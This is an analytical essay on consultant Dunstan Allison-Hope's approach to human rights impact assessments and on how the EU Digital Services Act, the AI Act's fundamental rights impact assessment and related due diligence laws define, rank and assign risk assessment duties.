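# Dunstan Allison-Hope on Regulatory Risk Assessments: the EU Digital Services Act, the AI Act and Due Diligence Laws

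## Allison-Hope's work and how human rights assessments were done before the new laws

Dunstan Allison-Hope is an independent consultant on technology and human rights. By his own count in *25 Insights, 25 Years* (2024), he has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments, most of them for technology companies. A human rights assessment is a study of how a company, product, policy or market may affect people's rights, with recommendations. For most of his career no law required these assessments, and companies commissioned them by choice. Consultants worked from a United Nations standard that no court enforces. Since 2022 the European Union has written similar duties into law, and Allison-Hope has set out what he thinks companies and regulators should adopt from the voluntary practice.

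The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose to society and to fundamental rights, and to undergo an independent audit. Nineteen services published their first assessments and audits in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

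The AI Act, in force since 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some (such as emotion recognition in schools) and puts strict rules on others. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess how high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that this duty does not cover every cloud contract or model partnership.

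The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires very large companies in any industry to find and address human rights and environmental harms in their operations and supply chains. It was still a proposal when Allison-Hope published his paper in March 2024, and the EU adopted it later that year.

### Career and interests

Allison-Hope joined the sustainability team at BT, the British telecommunications company, in 1999 and wrote its first four sustainability reports. In 2004 he moved to BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit that advises its member companies, and stayed for twenty years. His best-known early work there was the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies, investors, civil society groups and academics agreed on principles for free expression and privacy. According to BSR, he helped run the negotiations that led to its launch in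 October 2008.

Allison-Hope dates his first assessments under the UN standard to 2011 and 2012, and most of them to 2016 through 2023. He lists Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telia and AT&T among his clients, and the subjects range from facial recognition to Facebook's effects in Myanmar. He left BSR in 2024 and now works for himself, though he still advises BSR and its members. *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, a profile on the website of Sancroft, a consultancy he also advises, lists him as a board member of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist and violent extremist content online.

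Allison-Hope has interests that may bear on his judgments. The companies he assessed were paying clients, and the DSA now regulates services run by several of them, including Google and Meta. He took part in the first DSA risk assessments in 2022 and 2023, so when he judges how that law is working, he is partly judging his own work. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI rules from older fields. His four co-authors all worked at Google, and Google paid for his part.

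Not all of his opinions favour his own business. He complains that laws and guidance running to hundreds of pages suit the lawyers, accountants and consultants "who get paid to read them" but do little for people trying to change a company from inside. But he also thinks assessments do more good than audits, and he has spent a decade selling assessments. The 2024 paper is based on his experience alone, as he says at the outset, without research or interviews. It is therefore good evidence of what a practitioner with unusual access has seen, but much weaker evidence of how common any of it is.

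### The UN Guiding Principles and the steps of an assessment

The UN standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They have three pillars: states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and people who suffer harm should have access to remedy. A company meets its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, the continuing work of identifying, addressing, tracking and reporting the harm it does to people.

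None of this is legally binding on companies. *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector*, from CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression, traces the voluntary scheme to states' failure over decades to agree on a binding treaty for corporations. It calls the scheme "Better than nothing, but still quite insufficient" because the scheme has no clear mechanism for holding anyone to account.

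A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) applies the principles to one company, product, policy or market. The consultants begin with a list of rights, which BSR takes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants that followed it, the conventions on subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of the child, and the core labour conventions. They go through the whole list to catch harms that nobody had in mind at the start, and Allison-Hope reports that this has worked "countless times".

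Next, the consultants work out whose rights are at stake. Under Principle 18 of the UNGPs, companies should consult the people directly affected, and turn to experts or advocates only where that is not possible. The consultants focus most on groups who face more danger than others or have less say. BSR sorts the causes of such vulnerability into discrimination in law, discrimination in social custom, and disadvantage from circumstances such as poverty. It adds a category for people who may not speak up because they need to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants.

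Then comes ranking. A company can rarely deal with every harm at once, and Principle 24 tells it to start with the most severe. Severity has three parts:

- Scale is how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it.
- Scope is how many people suffer it.
- Remediability is how far a remedy could put the victim back in the position they were in before, or an equivalent one.

Suppose a messaging service leaks the home address of one political dissident. The leak affects only one person (scope), but it may threaten her life (scale), and no payment or apology would make her safe again (remediability). An hour-long outage that annoys ten million people would rank lower. All three criteria measure harm to the people affected, so a risk that would cost the company nothing can still rank first.

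Practitioners usually assess likelihood in addition to severity. BSR typically asks how likely a harm is over the next five years. This practice has spread beyond consulting. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), a framework for testing the behaviour of AI models, takes the three severity criteria from the UNGPs and likelihood from BSR and other practitioners.

A company's response to a harm should depend on how the company is connected to it. If the company causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use any influence it has, which practitioners call leverage, to reduce the remaining harm. If the harm is only directly linked to the company's products or services through another party, such as a customer or user, the right response depends on how much leverage the company has over that party and how severe the harm is. The National Academies'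 *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) describes using connection and leverage in the same way in assessments of AI.

The consultants then write recommendations. The company must track whether they work, report on them publicly and provide remedy to people who have been harmed. Throughout the process, Principle 11 means that the good a product does cannot offset a failure to respect rights.

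### Meta and end-to-end encryption

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that communication would shift towards private, encrypted services. That October his company, now called Meta, commissioned BSR to assess how extending end-to-end encryption to all its messaging would affect human rights. Lindsey Andersen, Allison-Hope and Michaela Lee worked on the assessment for nearly two years, and BSR published it as *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* in spring 2022.

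End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device, and not the company carrying the message, can unscramble it. WhatsApp already worked this way by default, Messenger offered it as an option, and Instagram was testing it with a small group. On its unencrypted services, Meta scanned images and videos for known child sexual abuse material, and it could give message content to police who presented a lawful order. If Meta encrypted all its messaging services this way, it would see the content of a message only if a user reported it.

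The BSR team thought the public debate was too simple in setting privacy against security, because encryption that keeps the police out of a criminal's messages also protects other people's messages from criminals, and a dissident's physical safety can depend on it. They found effects on many other rights too, among them freedom of association, freedom of movement and participation in government. They also noticed that the benefits come directly from the encryption, while the harms come mostly from people misusing the service. BSR judged that if Meta took suitable measures against those harms, it would be directly linked to them but would not cause or contribute to them. That is the most lenient of the three categories, and the judgment depends heavily on Meta taking those measures.

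Parts of the standard procedure worked badly for a company with Meta's 2.8 billion users. The team couldn't interview a fair sample of them, so it spoke to academics and to civil society groups working on privacy, child protection, violence against women, trafficking and terrorism. It conceded that future assessments might benefit from hearing affected people directly. In this assessment, one of the most prominent Allison-Hope worked on, the method was also much better at finding harms than at ranking them. Scope was almost always very large and nearly every risk was highly likely to occur, so neither criterion did much to distinguish one risk from another. Scale and remediability varied so much from case to case that the team considered them only at a high level.

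When rights conflicted, the team used a procedure they call counterbalancing to secure as much of both rights as possible instead of trading one off against the other. The tests come from international human rights law. A restriction on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary (no milder measure would achieve the aim), be proportionate (the damage to the right must not exceed the gain), and not discriminate.

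The hardest case was client-side scanning, in which software on the user's own device checks messages for child abuse material before they are encrypted. No one disputes that the aim is legitimate. Whether scanning is necessary depends on what else might work, and BSR's *What does it mean for human rights?* lists several measures that don't involve reading messages, such as easier reporting by users, analysis of metadata and patterns of behaviour, in-app help for children, and nudges that steer people away from harm. Proportionality is harder to establish because the same scanning techniques can detect many other kinds of content, so a tool built to find child abuse material would also be available to a government that wanted to search for something else. The tests don't resolve this dilemma, but they break a polarised argument into questions that evidence can help answer, such as how much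 abuse the milder measures would catch.

BSR made 45 recommendations. According to Meta's *Independent Assessment* (2022), the company committed to carrying out 34 and parts of another four, said it would study the feasibility of six, and declined to act further on one. Meta therefore accepted about three quarters outright, a high rate for advice it was free to ignore. But it made these promises on the day of publication, and the voluntary scheme did not require anyone to check whether it kept them.

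The BSR team had written that working out whether encryption is net positive or net negative for rights is "an inherently flawed exercise". But Meta announced their work under a headline stating that expanding encryption protects fundamental human rights. GigaLaw's news digest *Nonprofit Organization Endorses Meta's Plan to Expand Encryption* then reported that BSR had found the plan would do more good than harm, and that this gave Meta an argument against efforts in the United Kingdom and elsewhere to create exceptions for the police. It also noted that Meta had paid for the work and that BSR has a reputation for independence.

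The client also chose the subject of each assessment. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies on their policies, credits Meta for working with BSR on encryption and for publishing several abbreviated country assessments, but says Meta has been less open about matters more fundamental to the company.

### "How" and "what"

Allison-Hope thinks the assessments were worth doing. Depending on the case, he writes, they gave companies a foundation for dealing with harm, raised awareness inside and outside the company, improved understanding of the effects, and made companies more accountable when published. He says he is confident that all 120 are robust, which is a large claim to make about his own work. But he is struck by how many companies and products nobody has assessed, and by how quickly a finished assessment goes out of date.

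Allison-Hope argues that a human rights-based approach defines "how" a company should do business but does not always determine "what" business it should do. His example is whether developers should release generative AI models openly. People on both sides largely agree about the risks and benefits. Open release lets more researchers find faults but also gives bad actors easier access, and closed release does the reverse. They still disagree about which is better for human rights. He says the same of decisions to enter or leave a country, or to sell to the police or the military. An assessment can attach conditions to either choice, but the company often has to choose on other grounds.

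The encryption case fits this description. Zuckerberg had announced the move toward encryption seven months before BSR started its assessment, and the main recommendations concern how to encrypt with less harm.

The limit is convenient because it leaves the big decision with the client, but that doesn't make Allison-Hope wrong. When two options each endanger different rights of different people, a list of rights and a severity scale can describe the conflict but not resolve it. His argument is weaker when the harms are all on one side, since severe harm that a company cannot reduce is a reason not to proceed, and the UNGPs do not allow benefits to cancel it. In 2025, he and his colleagues moved some way towards this view. They wrote that risk management has a culture of "getting to yes", and that the process should also allow "getting to no", with some AI products rethought from the ground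 up or rejected. Their position allows an assessor to recommend against a launch, but they give no rule for when to do so.

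## Which harms the laws ask companies to assess, and how to rank them

In 2022, before most of the new EU laws applied, Allison-Hope and three BSR colleagues (Lindsey Andersen, Hannah Darnton and Ayesha Khan) argued that companies could prepare for all of them with one method based on the UNGPs. BSR's *Human Rights Everywhere All at Once* covers the DSA, the AI Act and the CSDDD. It also covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's privacy law) and the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which makes companies publish information about their effects on people and the environment.

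The four authors found at least part of the UNGP method (the full list of rights, ranking by severity, and attention to vulnerable groups) in each law. Several of the laws refer to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights.

| Law | What companies must do | Overlap with the UNGPs, according to BSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSA | Systemic risk assessment | Charter rights, vulnerable users, and scope, scale and remediability as possible criteria |
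| AI Act | Conformity assessment for higher-risk uses | Charter rights as the basis for classifying risk |
| GDPR | Data protection impact assessment | All Charter rights, with the most severe risks first |
| CSRD | Public reporting | Scope, scale and remediability decide what to report |
| CSDDD | Due diligence | The steps of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm |

The authors say that only the DSA has all three features, and their entry for the CSDDD does not mention ranking. There is still a good practical case for a single method, because a large social media company could come under all five laws, and its staff might otherwise study the same harm five times under five definitions. The authors suggest that companies reuse material from one assessment in the next, and that regulators agree on criteria for ranking harms. They warn that "even slight differences in scope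 or definitions can be counterproductive". Allison-Hope's later complaints about the DSA are mostly about such differences.

### The four risk categories of the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. Besides the yearly assessment, they must carry one out before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law doesn't define "systemic", but it lists four categories of risk:

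- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to the fundamental rights in the Charter;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changing a service's design, moderation or recommendation algorithms. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Rachel Griffin, *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, 2025).

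Allison-Hope and colleagues welcome the second category. The Charter gives companies an established list of rights to check against, which courts and other experts have interpreted for decades. They object to the other categories because they think a list of rights already covers them. They connect illegal content to the right to bodily security, civic discourse to the right to vote, and public health to the right to health. In their view, listing these subjects alongside human rights causes "unnecessary duplication and conceptual confusion". They want laws to present democracy, the rule of law and public health as parts of human rights, with direct references to the relevant treaties.

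The DSA's treatment of children shows that its risk categories can overlap. Recital 81, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, covers fundamental rights and mentions interfaces that exploit the inexperience of minors or may cause addictive behaviour. Recital 83, on the fourth category, covers the protection of minors and interfaces that may encourage addiction. A company assessing an endless video feed for teenagers could reasonably put it in either category, or in both.

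Companies can also use the categories to avoid treating a subject as a rights issue. Di Stefano (2026), in *The DSA as a Human Rights Due Diligence Instrument*, compared two of Meta's reports. In its DSA report, Meta linked hate speech to civic discourse and gender-based violence but not to fundamental rights. In its separate human rights report, it treated hate speech as a risk to several rights, including equality and the right to vote. This is one example from one company, but it illustrates the confusion that Allison-Hope and his co-authors describe.

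The mapping leaves gaps. The DSA's examples of illegal content include counterfeit goods and illegally traded animals, and selling smuggled parrots doesn't threaten anyone's bodily security. The Charter's right to vote covers only European Parliament and municipal elections, so a disinformation campaign before a national election fits under "electoral processes" better than under that right. International human rights treaties protect voting in national elections too, but Article 34 refers to the Charter.

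If the EU simply deleted the other categories from Article 34, a company doing the minimum could overlook voting and health. The rights that the article names are dignity, private life, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. The list is open-ended, but it mentions neither voting nor health. The proposal avoids this problem only if the new text names both.

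### Recital 79 and the severity test

A company that has identified its risks must decide which to deal with first. Under Article 34, it should consider their severity and probability. Recital 79 repeats this and gives examples of what a company "could assess": whether the harm may affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to remedy the harm and restore the earlier situation.

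In a footnote to his 2024 paper, Allison-Hope writes that this passage seems to be an attempt at the three UNGP criteria "but gets it wrong". He doesn't say what the error is, but comparing the two texts suggests that the recital includes one criterion twice and omits another. The number of people affected is scope, while irreversibility and difficulty of remedy both belong to remediability. Nothing in the recital corresponds to scale, the gravity of the harm for each person. The footnote contradicts the 2022 article, in which he and his colleagues credited the DSA with all three criteria.

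To see why the omission could matter, suppose an online marketplace foresees two equally likely harms. In one, a fraud filter wrongly bans 2,000 small traders, who lose their livelihood for four months until the company reinstates and compensates them. In the other, a leak exposes the birth dates of 2 million customers, and nobody can make those dates private again.

| Criterion | Traders lose their livelihood | Birth dates leak | Worse harm | In Recital 79's examples? |
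| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity for each person | High | Low | Lost livelihoods | No |
| Number of people | 2,000 | 2 million | Leak | Yes |
| Possibility of remedy | Good | Very poor | Leak | Yes, twice |

The leak ranks first on each of the recital's examples. It would still rank first even if the traders lost only one afternoon's sales, because none of the examples measures how much each person loses.

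The UNGPs also require the company to consider gravity, which can reverse the order. But the leak is still worse on two of the three criteria, and the UNGPs set no weights. An assessor who puts the gravest harm first would rank the traders' lost livelihoods first. One who multiplies the harm to each person by the number of people affected would need to estimate both harms. The leak affects 1,000 times as many people, so the lost livelihoods rank first only if each one is more than 1,000 times as bad as a leaked birth date. If each trader loses €8,000, the totals are equal when the leak does €8 of harm to each customer. A leaked birth date alone may well do less harm than that, but a leak that also helped criminals steal people's identities might do more.

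Gravity is especially important for the services that the DSA covers because, as in the encryption assessment, scope does little to separate one risk from another when a service has tens of millions of users. A company that also ignores gravity can rank risks only by remediability.

The recital is less restrictive than this makes it sound. It only gives examples, and the ordinary meaning of "severity" includes gravity. The DSA's drafters also used "gravity" in Article 36, which requires companies to consider the gravity of the threat when they respond to a public crisis. The law doesn't stop a company from applying the full UNGP test. Allison-Hope worries that well-funded compliance teams will follow the wording of the law even where it departs from good practice. That is plausible, but he doesn't give an example of a company that ranked its risks badly because of Recital 79.

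### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the law applies this formula-like definition to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Damage to human dignity is much harder to quantify than injuries, which are fairly easy to count, and the definition includes no method for judging how severe that damage is.

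Allison-Hope and colleagues think that existing business standards could fill this gap. They complain that the AI Act refers to neither the UNGPs nor the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a code of responsible conduct from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They expect companies to use inconsistent methods as a result. They also argue that staff at the banks, retailers and hospitals that buy AI systems are more likely to know these general standards than the specialist literature on responsible AI, so the standards would give them a common vocabulary with the companies that build the systems.

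The authors contrast the Act with the OECD's AI Principles, which have referred directly to the OECD's standards for responsible business since a revision in May 2024. They add that the US government's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework also left out both standards. The State Department published a supplement in 2024 to connect the framework to them, but later archived it.

The OECD comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The OECD was citing its own standards in a document that binds no company, whereas a reference to them in the AI Act could raise questions about what companies must legally do. The Act also contains similar ideas without naming their source. Article 7, as adopted in 2024, lists factors the Commission should weigh before adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, including the intensity of the possible harm, how many people it could affect and whether the outcome is reversible.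 These are close to scale, scope and remediability, but they guide the Commission in classifying uses. The Act's definition of risk gives no such list to a company assessing its own system.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most capable models can use to show they comply with the Act, has a related weakness. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the code includes fundamental rights among the types of risk developers should consider, but leaves them off its list of "specified systemic risks". Developers can still identify threats to rights through the code's general process, but the paper warns that large-scale discrimination could be as serious as the dangers on the list and still get less attention.

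### Can rights cover every harm?

Allison-Hope and his co-authors complain that the DSA's categories add complexity, and cite *Are Risks the New Rights?* (2025), by Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte of CELE. But Allison-Hope thinks the extra categories repeat what human rights already cover, while Del Campo and her co-authors think they are dangerous because they go further than human rights.

Their argument depends on human rights law, which protects most speech, including speech that offends or does some harm, and lets a state restrict speech only under strict conditions. No comparable body of law limits the term "civic discourse". If a company must reduce risks to civic discourse, it may suppress lawful posts that the state could not ban directly. The scholars give the example of a website for puppy owners, which is free to allow only pictures of puppies. If the state imposed that rule,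 it would have to justify restricting free expression.

They also think the DSA weakens the test of proportionality. It requires measures proportionate to the risk, rather than the least restrictive measure that works. Because the company estimates the risk itself, a higher estimate can justify a harsher measure. Companies also face large fines for doing too little, while Del Campo and colleagues had seen no investigation of a company for going too far to protect public health or civic discourse. They conclude that companies will find it safer to exaggerate risks than to insist on rights.

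Allison-Hope's approach partly addresses this. If a company treats vaccine misinformation as a threat to the right to health, it has to weigh that right against free expression. It can then use the tests of necessity and proportionality that BSR applied to client-side scanning. A company that treats "public health" as a separate category of risk is led less directly to those tests. The DSA requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures, and Recital 86 specifically mentions freedom of expression. But Griffin doubts that this will have much concrete effect without more guidance on how to resolve conflicts.

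But rewriting the categories would not change the fines or the state's power to impose them, and it might not make the law precise enough. Under European human rights law, people must be able to foresee how a restriction on speech will apply to them. Allison-Hope and his co-authors generally want laws to set broad outcomes and leave technical detail to industry standards, which are easier to update. That may suit risk management, but Del Campo and her co-authors see broad wording as the source of the problem when the subject is speech. They also criticise the UNGPs for lacking enforcement and penalties.

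The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its hardest content decisions, is closer to Allison-Hope's view. In *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments*, the Board argues that a separate category for rights encourages platforms to favour some rights over others and to ignore how the other risks affect rights. It recommends that platforms judge every risk by the UNGP criteria and likelihood, partly so that outsiders can compare services. Platforms should then, it says, apply the human rights tests for restrictions on speech when they choose how to respond. This agreement is not entirely independent, since Allison-Hope worked on a human rights assessment that helped to create the Board.

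The Board's proposal is also more modest than his. It keeps the four categories and applies human rights standards within each. The Commission could encourage this through guidance, without amending the law. Platforms would still have to examine elections and public health under their own headings, so the gaps in the 2025 paper's mapping would matter much less.

A harder objection is that some harms don't belong to any individual. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, and argues that societal harm can't be reduced to the other two. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) illustrates the distinction with a wrongful prosecution based on faulty facial recognition, which harms an individual. Collective harm is roughly the sum of such harms across a group, such as people with the same skin colour. Societal harm includes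 damage to democracy or the rule of law. In a passage reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Smuha adds that societal harm often comes from repeating a practice and may appear only long afterwards. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, makes a similar point about lawful AI systems whose effects accumulate while EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

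A recommendation algorithm might make each user's political news slightly more sensational. Everyone could still vote and speak freely, and no user could show a serious personal loss, but after ten years public debate might be much worse. The right to vote describes this harm poorly. Griffin says that almost every widely discussed platform issue she can think of could be framed in terms of fundamental rights, but she doubts that this is always the most useful way to frame it. She accepts that rights have an advantage over "civic discourse", because courts and scholars have at least spent decades working out what rights mean.

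Allison-Hope has a partial reply. Human rights include access to information and participation in public life, which are closer to this harm than voting is, and the scope criterion gives weight to small effects on very large numbers of people. He and his 2025 co-authors also want companies to study risks across whole systems, which would help with harms that no single company causes. But the severity test starts with harm to people, and a person may not notice any harm when an institution slowly gets worse. The DSA's separate category, though vague, is useful for this kind of damage because it requires the company to look at public debate as a whole.

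## Who should assess, how often and with whom

### Developers and deployers

Most human rights assessments in the technology industry study the company that builds a product. Allison-Hope thinks this misses much of the harm when the customer is another business or a government (a "deployer" in the AI Act), because the customer decides how to use the product. His examples are retailers, banks, car manufacturers and governments, which decide how closely to watch employees, what to do with customer data and who gets essential services. He has worked mainly for developers and writes, "I often wonder if I am engaging with the wrong company entirely".

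Suppose a developer sells one credit-scoring model to two banks, and the model scores recent migrants too low. The first bank automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off score. The second sends low scorers to a loan officer, who can check their payslips and overrule the model. Both banks get the same wrong scores, but the first refuses loans to far more migrants. The developer could correct the model, but it may never learn what either bank does with the scores. Allison-Hope accepts that developers often lack this information for good reasons, such as privacy controls.

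Allison-Hope would split the effort to reduce such harms about 50-50 between developers and deployers, and he estimates that the present split is about 90-10. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and because his clients are mostly developers, he may overestimate their share of the field's work. The paper is also inconsistent about the main claim: deployers have "as much influence" as developers in its heading, but "more influence" in a footnote that refers to the same argument. His practical advice, though, depends only on the weaker claim that deployers matter a great deal and get little scrutiny.

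AWO (2023), a data rights consultancy, reached a similar view in a legal opinion written while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It argued that developers cannot fully assess how a system may endanger rights once someone else is using it, so deployers should also make their own assessment.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the final EU AI Act includes such a duty, requiring some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Allison-Hope and colleagues discuss the Act without mentioning the FRIA, and he does not appear to name it elsewhere.

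The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. Of the deployers Allison-Hope lists, governments and banks will often have to do a FRIA, but retailers and car manufacturers usually won't. For example, a supermarket chain that uses AI to choose between job applicants doesn't have to do one, even though the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk area. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this "limited scope" and the "minimal procedural safeguards".

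The required contents also fall short of a human rights impact assessment (HRIA):

| Step in an HRIA | Closest requirement in Article 27 |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the product and its use | The deployer's process, and how long and how often it will use the system |
| Go through the full list of rights | Specific risks of harm, with no list to check |
| Identify affected and vulnerable groups | Categories of people likely to be affected |
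| Consult them | None |
| Rank harms by severity and likelihood | None |
| Recommend ways to prevent or reduce harm | Human oversight, and measures to take if the risks materialise |
| Track, report and remedy | Internal governance, complaint mechanisms, and notice to a national authority |

Apart from human oversight, the listed measures are for use after something has gone wrong, whereas the UNGPs begin with prevention. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to make clear that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations. It also wanted the people who carry out FRIAs to have fundamental rights expertise or get help from someone who has it. The Commission's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire for deployers and could include questions about some of the missing steps.

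Deployers were due to start doing FRIAs on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption covers every copy of a model that was on the market by the December 2027 date. If a developer first sold a credit model before December 2027, a private bank that starts using it unchanged in 2029 may therefore never have to do a FRIA.

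The same regulation lets deployers copy relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment into the FRIA. BSR recommended this kind of reuse in 2022, but it could lead organisations to look only at the rights they already know about.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives reason to worry about that. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, covering Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with developers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts.

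None of the developers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The study supports Allison-Hope's case for starting with a full list of rights, which would catch omissions like these. It gives less support to his 50–50 split, because developers did no better than deployers.

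The sample was small, and FRA does not present it as representative. The interviews took place before anyone had to do a FRIA. FRA had trouble finding organisations willing to take part. If those that agreed were the more confident ones, practice elsewhere may be worse.

FRA also found that people working with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. This matters because a developer can use an exception, which FRA calls the "filter", to classify a system as not high-risk if, for example, it only does preparatory work. FRA's example is software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help establish where they come from. An error that staff fail to correct could lead to someone being refused asylum. But if the developer decides that the filter applies, the authority using the software does not have to do a FRIA.

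### One-off assessments and risk registers

BSR took nearly two years to assess Meta's encryption plans, long enough for circumstances to change. Allison-Hope has seen assessments go out of date because a product gained new functions, a coup or a war changed the setting, or people started using the product in ways nobody predicted. He adds that following up an old assessment can waste effort, because a company may diligently report progress on recommendations that no longer fit.

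Allison-Hope would keep one-off assessments as a starting point but put more effort into continuing work, centred on a risk register. This is a standing list of risks to people, modelled on the list of business risks that companies already keep. The company would review the register at set intervals, talk regularly to outsiders who know the social context, and run complaint channels that show where harm is occurring. It would also train product teams to spot risks themselves. He suspects that some of his most lasting influence came from training rather than from his assessments.

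A hypothetical company runs a chatbot for teenagers. Its register lists the risk that the chatbot responds badly to a user who talks about self-harm, with a filter on written messages as the safeguard. In March the company adds a voice mode. In April, complaints show that the filter misses spoken messages, so the company raises the risk's likelihood rating in the register and extends the filter to speech. An assessment finished in January would still describe a text-only product.

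A register can become outdated too, if reviewers copy last quarter's entries without looking for missing risks. A fresh assessment of every right is better at finding the surprises that Allison-Hope values. His case for registers includes no example of a company that prevented more harm by keeping one. But Allison-Hope and colleagues make a good point that small companies can reach users worldwide within months, and may be able to maintain a register long before they can pay for a full assessment.

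The Digital Services Act partly fits this model, because it requires assessments before major launches as well as every year. The 2025 paper warns that a yearly cycle may be too slow when abusers keep changing tactics, and recommends cybersecurity methods such as live threat intelligence and incident response. Yet in 2024 Allison-Hope suggested reviewing registers annually. The important difference is therefore what a company does between reviews. A platform could maintain a register all year and use it to write its DSA assessment.

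The FRIA is much closer to the one-off assessments he criticises. The EU AI Act requires it only for the first use of a system. After that, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that something on the required list has changed, and the article sets no date for a review. A welfare office that never checks how its system is working will have little reason to think anything has changed. The complaint mechanisms that the FRIA must describe could alert the office, if people know the system exists and how to complain about it.

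Deployers may also rely on an earlier FRIA, or on the developer's assessment, in "similar cases". This saves work, but it weakens the reason for assigning the job to deployers, which is that the same system can do different harm depending on who uses it. If the first bank in the earlier example relied on an assessment from the second, where loan officers check low scores, it would badly underestimate its own risk.

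### Whom companies consult

Under the UNGPs, companies should talk to affected people before they turn to experts. Allison-Hope has found that the two groups can want very different things, especially when a company is deciding whether to work in a country at war or under an authoritarian government. In his experience, organisations in the US and Europe tend to stress the risks of staying, while people inside the country tend to stress the risks of leaving. He thinks companies' rush to leave Russia and Myanmar may have made things worse for people there.

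This testimony is valuable but may be biased. In a dictatorship, the people willing to speak to a company's consultant may be those who can do so safely or whose jobs depend on the company staying. Exiles can sometimes say things that people inside the country cannot.

Good consultation also takes a lot of resources. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that AI can affect anyone, anywhere, and that the people running the discussions need skills such as negotiation and conflict resolution. Participants without technical training may need help to take part on equal terms. The authors therefore don't want regulation to make companies start separate consultations from scratch for compliance. Staff who work on human rights, content policy and user research already talk to outsiders "to run the business", and they think these conversations should count as evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

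They also worry about formal records, because an activist may describe her government's online surveillance frankly in a private meeting but not if she expects regulators and journalists to study her words for years. They would therefore let companies submit anonymised summaries and show what they have learned over several years. Companies could add public events, such as those on DSA risk assessments held by the Global Network Initiative and the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry body.

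A company that writes its own anonymised summary can leave out the criticism it liked least, and an outsider cannot tell. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. ENNHRI asked for "meaningful transparency" in FRIAs.

The two needs conflict less than the paper suggests. A company can protect the activist's identity without hiding its own decisions. It could publish when it held consultations, what kinds of groups took part, what they objected to and what it changed as a result. An auditor could check this against confidential notes. If a group is so small that even a general description would identify someone, the company could show the details only to the regulator. Allison-Hope and his co-authors support part of this, since they want companies to be more open about how they use what they hear.

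Their proposal is weakest on user research. Studying whether customers understand a privacy setting reveals little about people harmed by a product they never use, such as a woman whose former partner tracks her with a hidden device. If every conversation counts equally as consultation, a company could meet a duty to consult with ordinary product testing. That would suit large companies such as Google, where the four co-authors worked.

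The paper may also overestimate how tightly EU law controls consultation. The DSA's articles on risk assessment don't require it. Its Recital 90 says platforms should involve users, affected groups and civil society "where appropriate", and Recital 96 of the AI Act says only that deployers "could" involve such groups in a FRIA. For the FRIA, too little consultation is a more likely problem than too much paperwork.

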